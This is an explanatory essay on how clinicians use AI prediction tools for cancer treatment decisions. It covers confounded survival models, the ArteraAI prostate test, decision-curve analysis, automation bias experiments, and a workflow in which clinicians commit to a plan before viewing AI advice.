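Some software predicts survival under each of two treatments. The difference between the two predictions may come from differences between the patients who received each treatment, rather than from the treatments themselves.

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 men with surgery and 100 with radiotherapy. Its surgeons prefer to operate on fit patients, so 80 of the surgical patients were fit, compared with 20 of the radiotherapy patients. The rest were frail. If both treatments work equally well, and 90% of fit men and 60% of frail men live for ten years after either, ten-year survival is 84% after surgery and 66% after radiotherapy. Software trained on these records without data on fitness would wrongly predict that choosing surgery raises a patient's chance of living ten years by 18 percentage points.

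A calibration audit would not catch this error, because the software predicts 84% survival for surgical patients and 84% of them survive. The error is to assume that the men who had radiotherapy would also have had an 84% chance of survival with surgery. Developers can correct for fitness if the records include it, but doctors also choose treatments for reasons they never write down.

Vickers and colleagues describe two sounder ways to predict an individual's benefit. The first is to build the model from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets each treatment. The second is to predict a patient's risk without treatment from ordinary records, then apply the proportional reduction in risk found in a trial. The second method needs less trial data but usually assumes that treatment reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion.

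### The ArteraAI prostate test

Evidence from randomised trials supports the claim that the ArteraAI test, which combines biopsy images with clinical findings, predicts who benefits from adding hormone drugs to radiotherapy. The test does not predict whether surgery or radiotherapy would suit the 66-year-old better, so its prediction about hormone drugs matters only if he chooses radiotherapy.

In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Artera, developed the model on data from four trials. They then tested it, without further changes, on a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone drugs. Usable biopsy slides were available for 1,594 of the men, half of whom had at least 14.9 years of follow-up.

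| Test result | Men | Metastasis by 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone drugs | Absolute benefit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 points (5.4 to 15.5) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points (−2.8 to 3.7) |

Because patients were randomly assigned to get the drugs or not, the difference within each row is a fair estimate of the drugs' effect. The proportional effect also differed between the two rows by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01), which is the evidence that the test is predictive as well as prognostic.

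Artera overstates this result on its website, where it writes that only about a third of men "actually benefit" from adding the drugs. A third of the men tested positive, but most of them would have avoided metastasis without the drugs. The drugs prevented metastasis in about 10 of every 100 men who tested positive, or about 4 of every 100 men in the trial.

Suppose the 66-year-old would accept four months of hormone drugs for a three-point reduction in his risk of metastasis. After a positive result he should accept them, since the whole interval lies above three points. After a negative result the best estimate is a half-point benefit, which favours declining, although the interval extends just past his threshold. That estimate may be too low for him, because about a third of the men in RTOG 9408 had low-risk cancer by the standards of the time, while his is unfavourable intermediate-risk.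 *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports that hormone drugs cut metastasis at 15 years from 24% to 10% among men in his risk group in that trial. His urologist should ask Artera for results in unfavourable intermediate-risk men alone.

His priorities also affect how useful the test is. Spratt and colleagues did not find that men with a positive result gained more overall survival from treatment than the others. They reasonably explain that such a difference would be hard to detect because 78% of deaths in the trial had causes other than prostate cancer. Still, a man who cares mainly about living longer should know that the test has not been shown to predict who will live longer with treatment.

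The positive and negative labels also leave out detail. The model gives each man a continuous score, and the developers set the cut-off so that about a third of the men in their development data would be labeled positive, so two men with almost the same score can get opposite labels. Efstathiou advises clinicians to ask where a patient's score falls in the whole distribution.

The NCCN added the test to its prostate guideline in 2024. According to Urology Times (2024), it made the test a category 2A recommendation, meaning the panel agreed on it despite lower-level evidence, and rated the evidence as Level IB, a grade for studies that use stored samples from earlier trials. The 2026 guideline still highlights the test, UroToday reports. That guideline had reached its fifth version by May, when Spratt, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) summarised it in *NCCN Guidelines® Insights*, so clinicians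 should check the latest wording. The listing does not mean that regulators have approved the predictive claim. Artera states that the FDA has not cleared its laboratory test, and the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate for prognosis.

When Wegener and colleagues published their plan for ASTuTE, an Australian study of 800 men, nobody had prospectively measured how useful the test is in everyday practice. Doctors and patients record their shared decision about hormone drugs before and after seeing the result, and the main measure is how many decisions change. A changed decision is not necessarily a better one, as with the tumour-board decisions that changed after Watson's advice. The researchers will also follow disease control and quality of life for about five years, but every man gets the test, so there will be no untested group to compare them with.

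### Decision-curve analysis

The benefit rule helps one patient decide about one treatment. Decision-curve analysis uses the same idea to ask whether patients would do better if their doctors followed a prediction model. For models that predict treatment benefit, Vickers and colleagues start with a randomised trial and choose a threshold, T. The model recommends treatment for everyone whose predicted benefit is above T. The researchers keep only the patients whose random assignment happened to match the model's recommendation, and count how many had treatment and how many had the bad outcome. They then calculate:

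net benefit = fall in event rate − share of patients treated × T

In their invented example, 400 of 1,000 patients die without chemotherapy and 350 die if all of them have it. If doctors follow the model, 650 have chemotherapy and 355 die. With a threshold of five points, treating everyone has a net benefit of 5 − (100% × 5) = 0 points, and using the model has a net benefit of 4.5 − (65% × 5) = 1.25 points. Using the model is better because 350 fewer people have chemotherapy and five more die, and at this threshold one death counts as much as 20 courses of treatment.

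Repeating the calculation for a range of thresholds gives a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues did this with data from 3,302 patients in seven trials of chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. The model's discrimination was modest (0.655, where 0.5 is chance), but patients with thresholds of 4 to 10 points did better on average by following it. At a threshold of five points, the gain was equivalent to sparing 16 in every 100 patients chemotherapy with no extra recurrences or deaths.

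At a threshold of two points, following the model did harm equivalent to one extra recurrence or death for every 143 patients. People who would accept treatment for a small benefit lose a lot if they skip it because of a wrong prediction, so they did better by having chemotherapy. Patients who wanted a benefit of 12 points or more also did slightly worse with the model than with no chemotherapy. These figures apply only to that colorectal model, but they are a reason for caution in a case like Joan's. Before she declines chemotherapy because her predicted benefit is 1.5 points, her oncologist should find out how the model performs for patients with low thresholds.

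Most published decision curves are about finding disease, and use a different formula:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the lowest probability of disease at which the patient would want action, such as a biopsy. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine a test for men with raised PSA, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. The test detects 40% of those cancers and is falsely positive in 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it gives 40 true positives and 90 false positives.

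| Threshold (pₜ) | Net benefit of biopsy only after a positive test | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 |

Men who want a biopsy only if their risk is at least 10% do better with the test, but men who would want one at 5% do better having the biopsy straight away, because the test misses 60 of the 100 cancers. Net benefit also depends on calibration. If a model's risks were all ten times too low, a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and would probably not have a biopsy.

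The method's main limit is that each point on the curve uses one threshold for every patient. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have Joan's threshold of two points, half have Maria's threshold of six, and chemotherapy offers them all four. The average threshold is four, so the analysis shows no difference between treating everyone and treating nobody. Yet either policy would give half the patients the wrong treatment. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to test a range of thresholds, chosen with clinicians and patients, because a single one is unlikely to suit every person and setting. If a model does best across the whole reasonable range, clinicians can use it without knowing each patient's threshold. If it does best over only part of the range, they need to know whether the patient's threshold falls in that part. The curve is for judging models, and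 Vickers and colleagues say it is not for direct use in the clinic.

### How much weight to give the score

How much weight a confidence score deserves depends on whether it is reliable for patients like this one and whether the choice is preference-sensitive. A clinician can judge whether a choice is preference-sensitive by comparing the predicted benefit with the thresholds that reasonable patients hold. A four-point benefit from chemotherapy is well within the range of thresholds in the surveys, so the choice depends on the patient's preferences. Antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, an example from the 2007 paper, help so much and do so little harm that almost any threshold leads to the same choice.

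| | Preference-sensitive choice | One option suits nearly every patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reliable** | Some weight in deciding which options are medically sound, but none in choosing between them | Substantial weight; if the clinician disagrees with the tool, one of them may have missed a fact |
| **Score unreliable or unchecked** | No weight; use trial results and the patient's threshold | No weight; use the guideline and the tumour board |

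A well-calibrated outcome probability deserves more weight in a preference-sensitive choice than the confidence scores in the table, because it can supply the benefit and harm figures that the patient needs. A confidence score that is too high can still be useful. If a local audit finds that reviewers accept 76% of recommendations scored at 90%, the clinician can use 76% instead of discarding the score.

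The 66-year-old's choice between surgery and radiotherapy depends on his preferences, and nobody has yet checked whether the 92% score is accurate. An audit might help confirm that surgery is a sound option for him, but the guideline already establishes that. Even a perfect result would give no reason to favour surgery over radiotherapy, so the urologist can start discussing side effects with the patient without waiting for an audit.

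### The objection that values resist numbers

Many people would find it strange to describe a recurrence as 17 or 50 times as bad as chemotherapy. A woman may want to see her daughter married, or feel she owes it to her family to try everything, without putting a number on either. She may also be unable to say whether her threshold is three points or five. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate expected utility theory, so a calculation based on it may not describe how a patient thinks.

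Clinicians and patients already weigh the benefits of treatment against its harms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors usually do this by intuition, and treat only when the probability of disease passes some threshold. An oncologist who says that chemotherapy "isn't worth it" for a one-point benefit has applied a threshold without stating it. The patient's threshold may be different, and writing the number down gives the patient a chance to disagree with it.

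The patient does not need an exact threshold either. If the predicted benefit is four percentage points, the oncologist only has to know whether her threshold is above or below four. He can ask whether she would have chemotherapy if it spared 4 in 100 women like her a recurrence. If she can't decide, her threshold is probably close to four, and neither choice would be a serious mistake by her own standards.

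The oncologist should use the calculation to check a patient's choice, not to make it. Suppose Maria says she would need a benefit of six points, hears that the estimate is four, and still asks for chemotherapy. The oncologist should ask whether she misunderstood the estimate, whether her family is pressing her, and whether her threshold left something out, such as how much she would blame herself if she declined chemotherapy and the cancer came back. If Maria understands the figures and still wants treatment, her considered choice is better evidence of her values than the threshold she gave earlier, and the oncologist should correct the threshold.

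## How scores change clinicians' decisions

The urologist probably leans towards one treatment before he opens the tool. Seeing "Confidence: 92%" beside surgery may change his view, strengthen it, or have no effect. Whether the patient benefits depends on how sound the advice is and how well the urologist can judge it.

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the tool might recommend active surveillance based on Grade Group 1 from an old biopsy, and the urologist might agree even though the new report open on his desk shows Grade Group 3. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which a clinician misses something because the machine did not flag it. If the software cannot read scan reports and shows no warning,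 the urologist may never open the one that describes a suspicious spot on the man's pelvis.

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. A urologist who saw the tool make a bad mistake last week may dismiss it today when it correctly places a patient in a higher risk group based on a new PSA result.

Researchers can count these errors only when they know the right answer. For the 66-year-old, surgery and radiotherapy are both sound, so neither choice is an error in itself. The risk is that his clinicians will choose based on the ranking before anyone asks him about incontinence or hormone drugs. None of the experiments described below measured this risk.

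### When a model contradicts a trial

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested how physicians choose when a model's prediction for one patient conflicts with the result of a clinical trial. Thirty-two physicians worked through 12 versions of one invented case, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma. The versions differed in his general fitness, kidney function, lung disease and the genetic risk of his cancer. The physicians chose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue", so they couldn't rely on what they knew about real drugs.

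Each version gave them information in steps:

1. They saw the trial result, which always showed that red held the disease back for longer, with similar side effects. A banner showed whether this man would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw the model's prediction for this man, which agreed with the trial in some versions and contradicted it in others.
3. They read how well the model had performed on outside data and whether its training data included patients like him.

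After each step they picked a treatment and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 10.

In the simplest version, the man resembled the patients in both the trial and the model's training data, and both the trial and the model favoured the red treatment. All 32 physicians chose red before and after seeing the model's prediction, and their final confidence was 7.8, the highest in the study. When the model contradicted the trial, many physicians changed treatment as soon as they saw its prediction.

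| Model's prediction for this man | Trial and model both covered such patients | Only the model did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survival benefit from red, similar side effects | 66% changed | 56% | 72% |
| No survival benefit from red, worse side effects with red | 88% | 72% | Not tested |
| Survival benefit from red, worse side effects with red | 28% | 38% | Not tested |

The physicians made these changes before step 3, so they did not yet know whether anyone had validated the model. They also gave survival more weight than side effects, whether the survival estimate came from the trial or the model. Most stayed with red when the model predicted only worse side effects.

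Hussain and colleagues interpret the pattern as automation bias. That is plausible, but the changes in the first two columns are weaker evidence for it than they look. Because the researchers invented all the data, no treatment was actually better, and nobody can say which physicians were wrong. For a man too ill to have qualified for a trial, a prediction based on similar patients could be a better guide than the trial's result. Even if he would have qualified, the trial reports an average that may not apply to someone with high-risk disease.

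The decisions in the last column are harder to defend, because most of the physicians who switched treatment kept their new choice after losing the main reason for it. In that version, the man did not fit the trial, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue when they saw the model's prediction. They then learned that the model had not been trained on anyone like him. Only three changed treatment again, although confidence in the choice fell across the group.

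Some physicians instead favoured the trial result over the model. One wrote that when the two disagreed, the model's data were "easy to throw out". When a trial result is on the same screen, a physician who doubts the model can rely on a more familiar kind of evidence. Experiments that show physicians only a machine's advice cannot detect this.

The sample was small and unusual. Hussain and colleagues invited 284 physicians, and 32 (11%) took part. All were aged 40 or under, 29 were still in training, and half were internal medicine residents who might never choose a myeloma regimen alone. They could not wait, order a test or ask a colleague. The screen also labelled the trial data "Population Level" and the model's output "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant to the patient. The data are from early 2023, before most doctors had much experience with AI tools, and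 habits may have changed since.

### Changing the radiation dose

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied how clinicians choose doses in adaptive radiotherapy, a decision with many possible answers. In this treatment, doctors check how a tumour is responding partway through and can then raise or lower the dose for the remaining sessions. Nine clinicians each set doses for eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians each set doses for nine patients with liver cancer, giving 72 decisions per cancer. For each patient, they first chose a dose using the scans and the treatment plan. They then saw the software's recommended dose and its estimates of tumour control and harm, and chose again.

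The clinicians changed 57% of their lung decisions and 47% of their liver decisions. Most changes brought the dose closer to the software's, and the further a clinician's first choice was from the software's dose, the larger the change tended to be. Some clinicians raised doses and others lowered them, so the average dose barely moved in most comparisons. A hospital that monitored only average doses could therefore wrongly conclude that the software had no influence.

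Two of the nine lung clinicians changed none of their decisions, while another changed all of them. One of the two explained that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. This could be good judgement as easily as under-reliance, since the clinician objected to the software's whole strategy on the basis of published evidence. The same clinician did change two liver decisions. The other gave the software the top trust rating, 5 out of 5, for every patient, which suggests that asking doctors how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out how much they use it.

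A comment on one of the liver decisions suggests that the clinician was responding to the software's predictions as well as to its recommended dose. The software was trained on data from 99 liver patients, and treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of them. With so few failures in the data, it predicted similarly high tumour control at almost any dose. The clinician noticed this, wrote that leaving out the last two sessions "should be an option", and lowered the dose from 7 to 4 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session, close to the 4.2 the software had recommended.

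That may have been a good decision, because a lower dose spares the liver. But a curve can be flat because dose makes little difference or because the data contained too few failures to show its effect. About three-quarters of the changed liver decisions lowered both predicted tumour control and predicted harm. If the curve was flat only for lack of data, some of these patients would have lost more tumour control than the screen showed.

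### Why agreement is not accuracy

Doctors agreed with each other more after seeing the software's advice. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when doctors' doses for the same patient are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The correlation for single doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. Agreement was still low, and the confidence intervals were wide.

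More agreement sounds like progress, since a patient's dose should not depend on which doctor happens to be on duty. But any shared advice brings doctors closer together, whether it is right or wrong. Take two doctors who each answer a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree in 52% of cases (both right in 36%, both wrong in 16%). Now let both copy a tool that is also right 60% of the time:

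| | Working independently | Both copying the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor is right | 60% | 60% |
| The doctors agree | 52% | 100% |
| Both are wrong | 16% | 40% |

The two doctors now agree almost twice as often, but neither is more accurate. The patient is worse off in one respect, because a second opinion no longer catches mistakes. When the doctors worked independently, they disagreed in 48% of cases, and each disagreement was a sign that one of them was wrong. A tumour board loses part of its value in the same way if every member has read the same recommendation beforehand.

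Nobody knows the best dose for the patients in the radiotherapy study, so Niraula and colleagues could not measure accuracy. They used the software's own model to estimate each patient's chance of tumour control without complications, on a scale from 0 to 1. When clinicians changed their decisions, this estimate rose by an average of 0.001 in lung cancer and 0.006 in liver cancer, although the median change in lung cancer was a slight decrease. Niraula and colleagues interpret these figures as an overall improvement, but the gains are tiny and the test is lenient, because they scored the decisions with the same model that influenced them.

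The patients also came from the data used to build the software, so its predictions were probably better than they would be for new patients. Few hospitals adapt doses in this way, so the clinicians may have been warier of the advice than they would be for a familiar treatment.

### Predicting who benefits from immunotherapy

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model made doctors' predictions more accurate. They used past cases with known outcomes from I3LUNG, an international project on immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten less specialised doctors (residents and general oncologists) each assessed ten patients. The doctors predicted whether treatment had controlled the disease, meaning that the tumour had shrunk or stayed stable, and how long each patient had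 lived. They then repeated both predictions with help from the model, which used nine routine clinical and blood findings.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about disease control | 57% | 65% |
| Patients with disease control whom doctors identified | 72% | 87% |
| Patients without control whom doctors identified (calculated from the other figures) | About 29% | About 24% |
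| Correct survival range, out of five | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Agreement between specialists and the others on disease control (kappa) | 0.11 | 0.48 |

In the paper, the rise from 72% to 87% is in sensitivity, the share of patients with disease control whom doctors identified. A doctor can raise sensitivity simply by predicting control more often. UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), a press release from one of the hospitals involved, instead describes the rise as an improvement in AUC, another name for AUROC. An AUROC of 0.87 would mean that doctors had become very good at telling patients with disease control from those without it.

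That explains part of the gain here. Treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so predicting control every time would have been 65% accurate, the same as the doctors' accuracy with the model. The published figures imply that doctors predicted control in about 72% of assessments without the model and 83% with it, as they became more optimistic about all patients, including those whose cancer was about to progress.

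The doctors also became somewhat better at distinguishing patients whose disease would be controlled from those whose disease would not. Without the model, they predicted control for 72% of the patients who had it and about 71% of those who did not, so their predictions were almost uninformative. With the model, the figures were 87% and about 76%, so the doctors were still falsely hopeful about roughly three in four patients without disease control. In a clinic, such a patient might start a treatment that will not help when a clinical trial or comfort care would have suited them better.

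Survival predictions also improved. The paper reports a 36% rise in the probability of a correct answer, which was a rise of six percentage points. Random guessing among the five ranges would be right 20% of the time, so the doctors went from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

The statistical evidence for the rise in accuracy is borderline. One test gave p = 0.04, and an odds-ratio analysis of the same predictions gave p = 0.1. Every doctor saw each case first without the model and then with it. No comparison group saw the cases twice without it, so a second look alone might have improved some answers.

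### Following good and bad advice alike

Doctors in the I3LUNG study adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions. Specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other doctors followed 63.6%. Doctors were therefore only slightly more likely to follow correct suggestions than incorrect ones. The difference between specialists and other doctors may be due to chance, because the groups were small. Doctors also did not adopt about a quarter of the correct suggestions, which the study described as under-reliance.

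Doctors can make more accurate decisions with a tool even if they are as likely to follow its bad advice as its good advice, provided the tool is right more often than they are when the two disagree. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement.

| | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 60; doctor follows 70% of all advice | 42 | 28 | 14 more correct |
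| Tool right in 60; doctor follows 90% of good advice and 30% of bad | 54 | 12 | 42 more correct |
| Tool right in 40; doctor follows 70% of all advice | 28 | 42 | 14 fewer correct |

The doctor behaves the same way in the first and last rows, and only the quality of the tool differs. Quality can change in this way when a hospital buys software that a vendor tested elsewhere. In I3LUNG, the model for disease control had an AUROC of 0.71 on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. On patients from Chicago, whom the developers had reserved for an outside test, its AUROC was 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Doctors who learned to rely on the model at one of the training hospitals could make worse predictions after moving to Chicago, even if they used it in the same way.

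### Evidence from outside treatment decisions

Researchers have studied reliance on AI more often in diagnosis than in treatment choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials and experiments in which doctors made diagnoses with and without AI.

In controlled experiments on reading medical images, including one on automation bias in mammography, readers were much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These two cases correspond to errors of commission and omission. In another trial, wrong advice from an LLM misled physicians who had been trained to use AI, so training does not fully protect doctors. Measuring how much it helps would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

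Under-reliance may explain why physicians in one trial gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Researchers randomly gave some physicians access to it while they worked through written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked questions that did not lead to them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

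Relying on AI has worked well in breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the reduced workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

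Doctors may also lose skill by relying on AI. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weakly designed ones.

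Doctors choosing cancer treatments probably also tend to follow wrong advice, since the I3LUNG doctors did so with predictions about their own specialty, but the size of the effect is unlikely to be the same. A reader who accepts a false "no cancer" can learn of the mistake from a later biopsy, and repeated feedback of this kind teaches people when to distrust a tool. An oncologist who accepts a poor treatment recommendation may see the patient relapse two years later and have no way of knowing whether another drug would have prevented it. Misplaced trust in a treatment tool could therefore last much longer.

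A treatment tool can make an error of omission by leaving a suitable option off its list, such as a newly approved drug or active surveillance, rather than by overlooking a visible tumour as a screening tool can. The clinician then has no wrong recommendation to notice. None of the three oncology experiments tested this, because each presented a fixed question, such as red or blue.

The benefits of AI in screening are a weak guide to its value in treatment decisions. In MASAI, the AI helped with a narrow task that has a definite answer. Choosing between surgery and radiotherapy is closer to the open-ended reasoning in the GPT-4 trial, and is harder still because the answer depends on the patient's wishes.

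### Does showing confidence or explanations help?

Many developers hope to solve these problems by showing clinicians more information, such as a confidence score, an uncertainty range or the reasons behind a recommendation. Ideally, clinicians would then follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. If they follow both more often, the added information has made the tool more persuasive without helping them tell good advice from bad.

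The myeloma study offers some evidence that specific facts about a model's limits can move physicians' confidence in the right direction. Physicians became more confident in their choice when they learned that the model had been trained on patients like theirs, and less confident when they learned that it had not. In three versions of the case, they also read whether the model had reproduced the trial's result in records of similar patients treated outside the trial. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it had not, although the changes were statistically clear in only one version.

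Treatment choices changed less. In the version where neither source fitted the patient, only three physicians changed treatment when they learned that the model had no relevant training data. Nine of the 32 did so in another version where the model also lacked relevant data, so the warning does sometimes affect decisions. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check against the trial, although they had just adjusted their confidence because of it. They may have responded to the words "successful" and "failed" without understanding what had succeeded or failed.

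A warning can even increase trust. In a follow-up interview, one physician called the missing training data "a disclaimer and not a big deal", because the model had performed well overall, and said the disclosure inspired more confidence "because it's being honest about it". Only six physicians gave interviews, so this reaction may be rare, but it is a reason for developers to test whether warnings make users more careful.

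Explanations have a mixed record too. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. They also cite evidence that seeing more of a model's workings can make its errors harder to detect. If a tool recommends surgery because of "age 66, good health, localised disease", a clinician will find nothing to object to because all three facts are true, yet they are equally good reasons for radiotherapy.

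In I3LUNG, doctors saw a chart showing how much each finding had raised or lowered the prediction. They became more accurate but still followed most of the model's wrong suggestions. Nobody in the study saw the prediction without the chart, so the effect of the chart itself is unknown.

The radiotherapy software came closest to showing a confidence score, with graphs of the uncertainty around its recommended dose and its predictions. Niraula and colleagues conclude that this transparency helps clinicians balance their reliance on the software, but they had no comparison group without the graphs. The clinicians' comments are more informative. Several complained that the predicted risk of harm to lung patients hardly rose with large increases in dose and that the error bars were too small. They could judge the curve implausible because they saw all of it and could compare it with what they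 knew about radiation. They could not have made that comparison with a recommended dose alone.

None of these experiments tested a display like the urologist's, which shows one percentage beside a treatment. The effect of such a score probably depends on whether it separates good advice from bad and whether the clinician reads it correctly. In the invented reliability table earlier, reviewers rejected 74 of the tool's 200 recommendations, and 59 of those had scores of 85% or lower. A clinician who double-checked everything below 95% would examine half the recommendations and catch most of the bad ones, while one who took the same scores at face value would accept many of the bad ones.

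Miscalibration can also turn a sensible habit into a source of errors. Suppose a clinician answers a certain yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If the tool disagrees and its true chance of being right is c, then

chance that the tool is right, given the disagreement = 0.3c / (0.3c + 0.7(1 − c))

When c is 90%, the tool is right in 79% of disagreements, so the clinician should usually switch to its answer. When c is 60%, the tool is right in only 39% of disagreements, so the clinician should usually keep the original answer. If the tool displays 90% when the true figure is 60%, a clinician who reasons perfectly will switch and be wrong most of the time. The inaccurate score causes this error of commission, and reading the score more carefully would not prevent it.

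How a tool words its output may matter as much as the score. In a study of emergency decisions, Adam and colleagues found that telling people what to do biased their decisions more than describing the situation did. Citing this finding, Hussain and colleagues showed physicians predicted outcomes instead of a recommended treatment. Most physicians still followed the model when it contradicted the trial on survival, so describing outcomes may reduce the influence of a model's advice without eliminating it.

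A descriptive screen would show the urologist the chances of disease progression, incontinence and erectile problems after each treatment, instead of "surgery first, 92%". He could still give those predictions too much weight, but he could check them against the ProtecT figures and read them out to the patient.

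## Using the tool in clinic and tumour board, and handling disagreement

The urologist saw "surgery, 92%" before he had written down a plan, so he can no longer tell how much of his preference for surgery comes from the tool's score. Following a fixed order of steps, in which he writes down his plan before seeing the score, would prevent this with his next patient. Researchers have tested only parts of such an order, mostly outside cancer treatment.

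| Step | What the clinician does | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | Writes down a plan, the main reason for it and how sure he is, before seeing the tool's advice | Tested in other fields; shown to be workable in one small tumour-board study |
| 2. Verify | Compares the facts the tool used with the original reports | Untested as a step, but studies show that tools often get facts wrong |
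| 3. Read | Reads the recommendation and opens its sources, then looks at the score | Reasonable, untested |
| 4. Compare | Finds exactly where the two plans differ | Reasonable, untested |
| 5. Settle | Finds out why they differ, then keeps the plan, changes it, orders a test or asks another specialist | Reasonable, untested |
| 6. Record | Notes the decision and the reason | Reasonable, untested |

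### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who has already written down a plan can compare it with the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. Those who judged first copied less of the misleading advice, and nearly all the benefit came when the AI was wrong.

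Experienced doctors also need to commit to their own judgement before they see the model's suggestion. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions cut even very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%. But judging the case first protects doctors only partly. Those in the immunotherapy experiment did so and still followed most of the model's wrong suggestions.

At step 5, it helps if the clinician has written down how confident they were before seeing the tool's answer, because this is hard to remember honestly afterwards. A clinician who was 60% sure has more reason to reconsider than one who was 95% sure.

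One tumour board has tried this order with real patients. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the cases of 17 patients at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, to two small LLMs, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. Both ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed, and saw the models' advice only after reaching a decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to revise a decision only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

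The board changed one recommendation out of 17 (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). Gemma had flagged an incidental finding on a staging scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination. Neither model led the board to choose a different cancer treatment.

| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliation) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
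| Board's first-line treatment ranked first | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Board's first-line treatment listed in full, at any rank | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Board members' ratings that called the advice potentially hazardous | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |
| Ratings that said it could improve the decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |

With so few patients, the true rate behind Gemma's 35% could be anywhere from 14% to 62%. Larger models would probably do better. The study also had no group in which the board saw the advice first, so it shows that the order is practical but not that it prevents automation bias. Buhr and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement in the board's recommendations would take about 240 patients.

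### Checking inputs and sources

The Mainz models made mistakes about facts in the documents they were given. In one case, a model mistook tissue sampling during an examination for an operation that had left tumour behind. In others, the models failed to account for earlier radiotherapy mentioned in the documents. The clinician therefore has to check that the tool's summary interprets the case correctly, as well as confirming that the facts are in the record.

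Tools that look up their own information can fail in less visible ways. The ASCO Post reports on a system for choosing immunotherapy in lung cancer that uses several AI agents, programs that each handle part of a task. The information it retrieved seemed meaningful in 98% of queries, but it used its software tools correctly in only 56% of cases. In 25%, data were missing or a tool failed, and in the rest it used the wrong tool or a useless one. Reviewers judged 6% of its statements harmful.

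Citations need checking too. Buhr and colleagues told their models to cite sources and to follow German guidelines first and European ones second, but did not give them the text of either, so the models cited guidelines from what they had retained in training. Other systems retrieve the relevant passage and work from it, which lets the clinician compare the advice with the source. With either kind of system, the clinician should open the cited passage and check whether it covers this patient. Doing this before looking at the confidence score makes the clinician less likely to accept a weak citation because of a "92%" score, though nobody seems to have tested this.

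### Time, and the case for showing the advice first

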